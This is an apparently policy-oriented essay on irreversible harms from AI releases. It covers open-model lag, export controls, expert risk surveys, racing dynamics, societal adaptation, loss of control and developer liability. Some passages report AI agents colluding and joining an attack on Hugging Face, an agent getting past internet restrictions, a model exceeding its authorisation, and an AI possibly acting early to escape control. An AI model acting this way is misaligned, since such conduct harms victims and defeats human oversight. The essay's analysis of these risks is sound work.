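The best-documented harm from openly released models is sexual imagery of children. *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2023), a report by a British charity that works to find and remove such material online, examines one dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a single month. The charity's analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law. Offenders favoured openly available image models because they could run them on their own computers, where no company could see or block their requests.

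Some of this harm is permanent. A child whose likeness appears in such an image can never be certain that every copy is gone. Removing the copies investigators find still helps her, because fewer people will see the image. New images can still be prevented, even though the models that could produce them will remain.

The figures count only what analysts found in one place, so they don't measure how common these images are. They also can't show how many of the images exist only because developers released the models, since some offenders would have used other tools. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues note that there is plenty of evidence of AI-generated criminal content in general, but little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

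### The attack on Hugging Face

Systems that a company keeps on its own servers can also do irreversible things. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR (August 2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

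The consequences of an attack like this differ in how far people can undo them:

| Consequence | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|
| Agents are still active | Yes, by stopping them |
| Agents can still get into the victim's systems | Usually, by replacing passwords and rebuilding the systems |
| Agents have copied private data | Partly, if every copy is in a known place |
| Someone has read the data | No |
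| Staff have lost days of work | No, though the company responsible can pay for it |
| The test setup lets agents out | Yes, by fixing it before the next test |

Copied data is the hardest to classify. OpenAI could search for and delete any copies that stayed on its own machines, but any that an agent had posted publicly would be as hard to recall as published weights.

Hugging Face's response also complicates the case against open models. @IT reports that the company tried to use closed models during the attack, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it defended itself with GLM, an open Chinese model. The irreversible release of GLM thus helped limit the damage from another company's closed model. One case can't settle whether open models do more good than harm, but any assessment of irrevocable releases should include it.

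### How soon open models catch up

The most capable models are still closed. How long they have capabilities that open models lack depends partly on what people measure.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score. In April 2026 Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. It had earlier estimated three months.

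The lag for any one model is very uncertain. Epoch AI's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes both GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5, which it released three days after. Averages over several models are more reliable, but they still depend on the quality of the tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a measured gap of four months would really be seven or eight. The post may somewhat exaggerate the gap, because outside companies that run open models for testers sometimes run them badly.

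On computer security, open models have been further behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a higher figure, but it used a different index and a newer open model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. Kimi K3 later did better than one of the models AISI had tested, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that it was still well behind the leading American systems. Kimi K3 also helped with offensive tasks without refusing, so nobody would need to remove its safeguards to misuse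 it that way.

The newest general estimate of the lag is shorter. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Doing well on one such test doesn't mean a model has caught up on the skills that worry security agencies.

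All of these estimates put the delay between three and ten months. Someone defending a hospital's computers has roughly that long between learning what a closed model can do and facing attackers who have an open model that can do it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

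However, open models catch up only because some developers keep publishing their weights. Meta used to publish its weights but has since moved to a closed model, @IT notes, and developers in general now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights. If Moonshot and a few others also stopped, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen. Like the owner who could hold back his reservoir's water, these companies can't treat the spread of today's leading capabilities as settled, because it depends partly on them.

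### Falling costs and the value of delay

Even if nobody published another model, other developers could reproduce a capability on their own. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), sets out an economic framework in which each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once one company has shown that a capability is possible, the cost tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More and more actors then find the capability worth acquiring, even if government policy stays the same.

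An invented example shows what this means for controls such as limits on chip exports. Suppose it costs 64 million dollars to reproduce a dangerous capability today, and that the cost halves every year. A control makes it four times as expensive:

| Number of actors | Worth to each | Affordable without the control | Affordable with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $32 million | after 1 year | after 3 years |
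| 100 | $8 million | after 3 years | after 5 years |
| 1,000 | $1 million | after 6 years | after 8 years |

The control delays every group by two years and stops none of them for good. More generally, if the cost halves every *h* years and a control multiplies it by *k*, the delay is:

delay = h × log₂ k

Quadrupling the strength of the control again would extend the delay by only another two years. At any given time, the control changes the decisions only of actors who can barely afford the capability or fall just short. By the eighth year, the authorities would also have 1,110 actors to watch instead of 10. Sytsma argues that they can prolong the delay by choosing enforcement methods whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows.

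The delay is temporary because the whole cost keeps falling. If using the capability to hurt people also required a rare material that always cost 2 million dollars, the thousand actors to whom such use is worth 1 million would never find it worthwhile. Sytsma similarly recommends using the delay to control the particular inputs that turn a capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models become common.

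The framework is deliberately simple and doesn't predict when any real capability will spread. Nor does it imply that controls are certain to fail. Sytsma says that a system of controls fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The cost of acquiring a model otherwise falls gradually, but publishing its weights cuts that cost to almost nothing in a day for anyone with suitable computers.

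### How much harm experts expect to remain

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI would do by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

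The experts did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for four of the 24 risks:

| Risk | Current practices | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
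| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

With pragmatic measures, the probability stayed above 10 percent for five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, and stayed at or above 5 percent for all 24. The experts evidently thought moderate efforts would help a great deal but leave much of the danger.

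The exact numbers deserve less trust. The participants specialised in AI risks and had no record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The threshold is also uneven, because 100 billion dollars of damage, which a single bad hurricane can do, is far less serious than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic measures short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a strict licensing law. The percentages can't be added up either, because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

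The remaining danger also differs from committed harm. The survey covered systems that developers hadn't built yet, and it included no question about whether stronger measures, such as a ban on the most dangerous development, could remove the risk that pragmatic measures would leave. A 12 percent chance of catastrophe after moderate effort may be a reason to make a greater effort, rather than the lowest risk anyone can achieve.

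### Whether further development is inevitable

People who argue that nobody can stop AI development usually point to competition. Each developer might prefer that everyone slow down, but if it slows down alone, a rival will get ahead. If racing is better for each developer whatever the others do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and all of them race. A study described in RAND's newsletter finds that the United States and China could face such a dilemma over artificial general intelligence, though they could also decide that the risks justify cooperating.

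Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself, thinks the game may be less hopeless than that. Suppose a country believes that humanity has a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. To complete his example, suppose the country values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at 0, and that each country is equally likely to win if both race. These are its expected scores:

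| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slowly** | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| **Country races** | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 16 = 33 |

The country should race if its rival races, but go slowly if its rival goes slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the rival sees things the same way, the situation is stable whether both race or both go slowly, and each side's expectations about the other help decide which happens. A government may therefore make a race more likely by announcing that its rival will never slow down.

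The result depends on the numbers. If the country valued a shared future at only 50, going slowly together would score 45, and it would do better to race whatever its rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, because the country would score only 33 if both raced. Carlsmith also accepts that a government may race anyway if it doesn't believe in the danger. The competitive argument gives a reason to expect racing, but showing that racing is inevitable would also require evidence about what the players believe and want.

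The evidence on whether China would slow AI development is mixed. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, points out that Chinese services must pass a security assessment before public release, and that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying American H200 chips, although these were better than the domestic ones available. A country developing AI as fast as it could would presumably have bought them. But Beijing wanted to build up its own chip industry, which could help it compete for longer, so the chip decision isn't much evidence that it would agree to slow down for safety.

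There is better evidence about companies, because OpenAI has repeatedly paused training and has dropped a planned release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that after the Hugging Face attack it paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models after an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access that month. Days later, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it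 was authorised to do.

These decisions refute the strongest version of the competitive argument, which holds that competition prevents any leading company from stopping even briefly. OpenAI stopped although its rivals had made no binding promise to do the same. The decisions are much weaker evidence that a company would accept falling behind. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", which means using an advantage over rivals to buy time for safety, and dropping out of the race. The August pause caused a two-week delay when the best open models were months behind, and training then resumed. OpenAI was also reacting to embarrassing failures that had already happened, and may have been trying to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits as well as protect the public.

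Other developers didn't wait, and by early December Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. PYMNTS reports that the French company Mistral had done the same with Large 4. One company's restraint can therefore delay a capability without preventing it, much like the export controls in Sytsma's framework. A longer delay would take an agreement or law that binds the other developers, and OpenAI's pauses don't show whether governments could achieve that.

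The weaker claim that someone will probably build more powerful systems before long may well be true, but it is a prediction about people who could decide otherwise. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that by 2030 progress will have stalled, continued at its present pace or accelerated dramatically, depending partly on unforeseeable technical limits and partly on what developers and governments do. OpenAI can retrain, withhold or delete GPT-6.1 Astra as long as the model's weights stay on the company's own servers, but Moonshot no longer has that choice with Kimi K3.

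## Limiting harm from AI capabilities that cannot be recalled

A hospital can limit the damage someone could do to its computers with Kimi K3, even though it can't control whether copies of the model exist. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that societies should put far more effort into this kind of protection. Most work on the risks of advanced AI tries to change which systems developers build or who can use them, which gets harder as training costs fall. By one estimate, the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government that tried to supervise everyone able to train such a model would eventually have to supervise very small companies, and perhaps private citizens.

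Restrictions also block good uses of AI. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to keep restrictions and pursue adaptation alongside them, as countries build sea walls while cutting emissions.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" takes as given which AI capabilities exist and how far they have spread, and describes three ways people can still limit the harm. They can make harmful uses rarer (avoidance), make those uses less likely to succeed (defence), and reduce the damage when they do succeed (remedy).

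Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping that someone will give away a password. If it works, he sells the company's designs to a foreign government. The measures in this table come from Bernardi and colleagues, but the numbers are only an illustration:

| Step | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | 200 attempts a year | 100 attempts a year |
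| Defend | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, let fewer people open sensitive files | 5% succeed | 2.5% succeed |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust them | $1 million of damage each | $0.5 million of damage each |

With no measures, the expected damage is 200 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year. With all three, it is 100 × 0.025 × $0.5 million = $1.25 million, an eighth as much.

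This assumes that the criminal doesn't react. AI lets him send extra emails at almost no cost, so if defence halves the share that succeed, he may send twice as many. If defence were the only measure, the expected damage would then be 400 × 0.025 × $1 million, which is $10 million again. The false documents would still halve the damage from each theft, however many emails he sent. Relying on defence alone is therefore risky when attacks cost almost nothing to repeat.

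Avoidance counts as harm limitation here because nobody can now prevent the capability from spreading. It would count as prevention if we considered only the attack, because it makes the attack less likely.

Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. In Britain, pedestrian deaths rose with the number of cars and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. But societies took decades to act on the evidence about smoking, and AI is changing much faster. Bernardi and colleagues recognise this and warn that some harms could become irreversible before institutions respond. They offer their lists of measures as illustrations and don't claim that any particular one would work.

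### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that restricting access to a given AI ability gets harder over time. Each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but matching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. A government can therefore track the most advanced models by watching a few enormous computing centres, but to keep a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from everyone, it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to search more places each year and would catch less.

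She proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see a dangerous capability coming and ends when anyone can get it. Much of it is the lag between closed and open models.

Suppose defences against a new kind of attack reach users at a steady rate and take 12 months to reach everyone. If the rollout continues after the capability has spread, the length of the buffer has these effects:

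| Buffer | Users protected when the capability spreads | Average time a user is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6 months |
| 4 months | 4/12 ≈ 33% | 2.7 months |
| 7 months | 7/12 ≈ 58% | 1.0 month |

With a 4-month buffer, two thirds of users are unprotected when the capability spreads, and that share falls steadily to zero over the next 8 months. The average exposure is therefore ½ × 8 × 2/3 ≈ 2.7 months. So although the buffer protects only a third of users in time, it removes more than half of the exposure.

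Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can wait longer before publishing a comparable open model, or defenders can start earlier because tests have shown that a capability is approaching. Gaining three months either way would extend a 4-month buffer to 7 months. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because companies' own tests had shown that capability approaching.

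Toner shares the worry that buffers will be too short. Progress could be so fast that several new threats arrive at once. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. The example's assumption of a steady rollout is also optimistic. A hospital that has to replace old equipment first may get no protection in the first six months, so a 4-month buffer would run out before it was any safer.

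How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If criminals are stealing from millions of people, protecting a third of them in time prevents a great deal of theft. But if one failed power grid would be a catastrophe and attackers can choose their target, securing 58 percent of grids offers little protection, because they can attack one of the others. An engineered disease could likewise spread from a single release. Toner's suggestions for reducing that danger include stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks faster and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. These measures would help wherever an outbreak started, and against natural diseases too. A short buffer is a reason to begin this work before anyone has identified the exact threat.

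### How ready societies are

Nobody knows how well most of these measures would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on whether efforts to make societies more resilient reduce harm from AI. Many of the measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. The report's examples mostly come from emergencies unrelated to AI. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because damage to roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. A hospital with excellent backups might also have to close because its blood supplier had no backups.

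Spending on resilience is also small compared with spending on AI itself. The UK's AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and OpenAI committed $50 million to initiatives such as public education about AI. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but the pledge also covers other causes, so we can't tell from it how much will go to resilience.

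Some defensive work can also help attackers. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for security holes, reportedly helped stop an attempt to exploit one in 2025. An attacker with a similar tool can search the same software. Such tools make people safer only if defenders repair the holes before attackers use them, which is one more reason to give defenders early access.

Measuring how prepared they are would help governments set priorities. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose assessing a country in three respects. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as poverty, a weak state or heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what is available in an emergency, such as medical stockpiles and security specialists. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies, such as training more specialists or screening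 orders for synthetic DNA.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the method on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The exercise pointed to gaps in medical stockpiles, in the screening of dangerous materials and in the government's own computer security. They gave no overall score because they had no standard of adequate preparation, or results from other countries, to judge Australia against. They also left out loss of control over AI because nobody had defined it clearly enough to measure preparation for it.

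In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) ask what a company adds to or takes from a society's preparedness. They drew up 16 indicators for companies that deploy AI agents and applied them to 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strongest where safety measures also help sales, as with security products and identity checks for agents. It was weaker on promises that could cost the company money, including duties to shut systems down, remedies for people its agents harm, and public reports of incidents.

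This study covers what one company discloses. Microsoft might do more or less than it publishes, and Simons and colleagues don't claim that other companies are similar. Still, one would expect this pattern from a business that pays for its own precautions while other people receive much of the benefit.

### Degrees of losing control

The third threat that Bernardi and colleagues consider is a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Institutions could avoid this by limiting automation where the stakes are high, defend against it by having people review decisions, and remedy it by removing AI systems that decide badly. These steps make sense only if people can lose some control without losing all of it.

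The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, defined loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It noted that such scenarios vary in severity, and that some experts consider them implausible while others consider them likely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared 12 scenarios by how many people they would affect, how badly, and how hard the harm would be to interrupt. They sorted failures into three degrees:

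- **Deviation** causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can still do it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough, and they don't estimate how likely each degree is. The middle category matters most for limiting harm, because part of the damage has already happened and people can still stop the rest.

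The attack on Hugging Face probably belongs in the first category. METR called it a misalignment incident because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. People stopped them, and they never came close to running anything essential to human life.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control by people's goals rather than by the AI's behaviour. People are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so whether they have control depends on whose goals are in question and how important those goals are. If an AI system that runs a city's traffic lights fails, the city loses control of the lights. As long as police officers can direct traffic, the city still controls whether ambulances reach patients, which is more important. On this account, disruption alone can make people lose control,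 even if no AI gains it.

Switching a system off may not solve the problem either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that control can become difficult long before a shutdown becomes impossible. If hospitals, banks and power companies depend on a system, they need alternatives before anyone can safely stop it. They also need to know which harms a shutdown can still prevent, because shutting the system down won't recover stolen data or undo a payment.

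In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated almost entirely on preventing loss of control rather than on what to do afterwards. He divides serious cases into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. Response plans can help only where control can be regained, but preparation, such as ensuring that people can always cut the power by hand, might keep that possible in some cases.

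He also recommends protecting supplies of food and medicine, because an emergency shutdown could itself do terrible damage. A government that knows its people can survive two weeks without computer networks is more likely to order a shutdown when it should. For accidents, he suggests automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. If an AI were deliberately resisting, officials would have to make the decisions and keep the restrictions in place until they were sure the danger was over.

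### Whether there would be anything left to manage

Gruetzemacher notes that people often dismiss such plans because they think humans would have no chance against a real superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals its makers didn't intend and would kill everyone in pursuing them. No one would survive to carry out a recovery plan, so they think the effort should go into making sure nobody builds it.

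*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes a similar statement from their institute, MIRI, that stopping AI development until someone has solved alignment is "the only reasonable response". Großmann replies that nobody will ever solve alignment once and for all, so the work of keeping AI safe never ends. He argues that human values change and conflict, that no general method can verify that a complex system will behave well in every situation, and that systems that are safe individually can do harm together.

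Großmann's argument may be right, but it doesn't show that the task is survivable. A task that never ends and that people can't be sure of getting right is frightening if one failure would kill everyone. Someone who accepted the argument and also expected a superintelligence to be unstoppable would have a reason to want a permanent ban instead of a temporary one.

The factual disagreement is about whether an AI that escapes human control will do so while people can still stop it. Gruetzemacher suggests that it might, because a system that expects its developer to replace it soon may take a risk and act before it is strong enough to win. A pessimist can reply that a really capable system would see the danger of acting early and wait, or that the time between being able to escape and being unstoppable could be too short to use. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face show that existing systems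 can fail in ways people can contain, but they can't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about far more capable systems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of serious failures would be bounded and do 1 unit of harm each, while 10 percent would be strict and do 100 units. The expected harm of a failure is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 units. A response plan that halves the harm of bounded failures but doesn't affect strict ones would reduce expected harm by 0.45 units. If the same effort instead made every failure 10 percent less likely, it would reduce expected harm by 1.09 units. Prevention is therefore better in this example, even though nine failures in ten would be manageable.

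Suppose the preparations would also turn one strict failure in ten into a bounded one that does half a unit of harm. That prevents a further 0.1 × 0.1 × 99.5 ≈ 1 unit of harm, for a total of about 1.45, and makes the plan the better choice. The case for response planning to reduce extinction risk therefore depends mainly on Gruetzemacher's claim that preparation can make some hopeless cases very harmful but survivable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it can do so in almost none of them.

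Even then, plans for the bounded cases would have some value, though less than prevention. Toner limits her argument similarly. She thinks adaptation is how people usually deal with dangerous tools, but is much less confident that it would help against machines more capable than people.

### Who gets protected and who pays

An average level of protection can hide large differences between users. In the earlier example, suppose half the users are rich enough to buy defences first, and the other half get them only after everyone in the first half is protected. A 4-month buffer then protects two thirds of the richer half and nobody in the poorer half. The average richer user is exposed for about ten days, and the average poorer user for five months. Extending the buffer to 7 months protects everyone in the richer half but only a sixth of the poorer half.

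Gandhi and colleagues count poverty and a weak state as vulnerabilities, so the people who wait longest may also be the least able to recover. This is a serious objection to leaving adaptation to the market, but a weaker one to adaptation itself, because governments and companies can change who is protected first. They can pay for a rural hospital's defences before those of a wealthy firm. They can also build a repair into widely used free software, so it reaches people who would never have paid for it. Old machines that no longer receive updates would still need replacing, which poor countries may not be able to afford.

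Adaptation also burdens people who didn't create the danger. The hospital has to train its staff and replace its computers because a company published a model that the hospital may never have used. Simons and colleagues consider the related objection that talk of "resilience" makes technology seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people who have to adjust. They found some of this in Microsoft's guidance, which leaves much of the work of safe deployment to customers.

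The objection is right that the developer should pay. But a hospital that refused on principle to protect its patients until the developer paid would leave them in danger. Someone should bill the developer, but the hospital should act now, just as the crew should break the lock on the gate.

A developer might also use adaptation as an excuse to publish a dangerous model, saying that society will adjust. This worry is partly about moral hazard and partly about bad reasoning. Bernardi and colleagues treat the spread of a capability as fixed, which is reasonable for a hospital because a hospital can't change it. But a developer deciding whether to publish can't treat its own decision as fixed, any more than the owner of the second reservoir could. It may point to defences that already protect people, but not to ones it only hopes others will build.

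### What developers owe after release

What a developer can do after release depends on whether it still controls the model:

| What people need | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| An end to an attack | Suspend the agents or accounts responsible | Warn likely targets and help them defend themselves |
| A repair for a fault | Correct the model for everyone | Publish a safer version and explain what is wrong with the old one |
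| An account of what happened | Keep records and let investigators examine them | Collect reports from victims and researchers, and publish them |
| Help for victims | Reverse the damage or pay for it | Pay towards it, even if the exact share is hard to prove |

Most of these duties resemble indicators that Simons and colleagues used, such as records of what agents do, ways to stop them, public reports of incidents and remedies for harm. Bernardi and colleagues add that developers should release systems in stages, which gives others time to adapt, and that governments should encourage them to provide AI for defence. A company that profits from a model and knows its weaknesses better than anyone else has a particularly strong duty to warn people. It still has that duty if the release was legal, and even if the release did more good than harm, just as the farmer deserved payment for a crop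 that the crew was right to flood.

A criminal who uses a published model is most to blame for what he does with it. But if the developer could foresee that use and published the model anyway, it helped create the danger and should bear part of the cost of limiting it.

Developers now have little financial reason to limit harm from AI capabilities they cannot recall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create, and lists liability and insurance among the ways to change that. Liability works best when victims can tell which model harmed them and its developer can afford to pay, but both conditions may fail once a model's weights are published.

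Suppose a release has a 2 percent chance of enabling an attack that does $500 million of damage, so its expected harm is $10 million. The developer is worth $100 million, and there is a 50 percent chance that investigators could prove its model was responsible. The most it can expect to pay is:

0.02 × 0.5 × $100 million = $1 million

Liability would therefore make the developer take account of only a tenth of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance could cover damages beyond what the company is worth, but it wouldn't help victims who can't prove which model the attacker used.

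The developer could make up the difference by paying a $9 million levy into a public fund some months before it published the weights. The fund would pay for defences and compensate victims who couldn't identify the model used to harm them. Publishing the weights ends the time available to prepare defences, so a payment on the day of release would come too late to protect a hospital, and damages from a lawsuit would come later still. Governments could also use some of the money to offer prizes for defensive tools that don't exist yet, or to promise to buy them, since private companies may see too little profit in developing them.

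The levy's weakness is that nobody can estimate the 2 percent chance precisely. A levy set too high could stop universities and small companies from publishing useful models that pose little danger, while one set too low would let developers pay a small sum to release harmful ones. A regulator could exempt models that add little to what is already available, start with a rough estimate for the rest and revise it as incident reports come in. The regulator should make the estimate itself, since a developer that pays according to its own estimate has a reason to guess low. It should also be able to refuse the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe no fund could repair.
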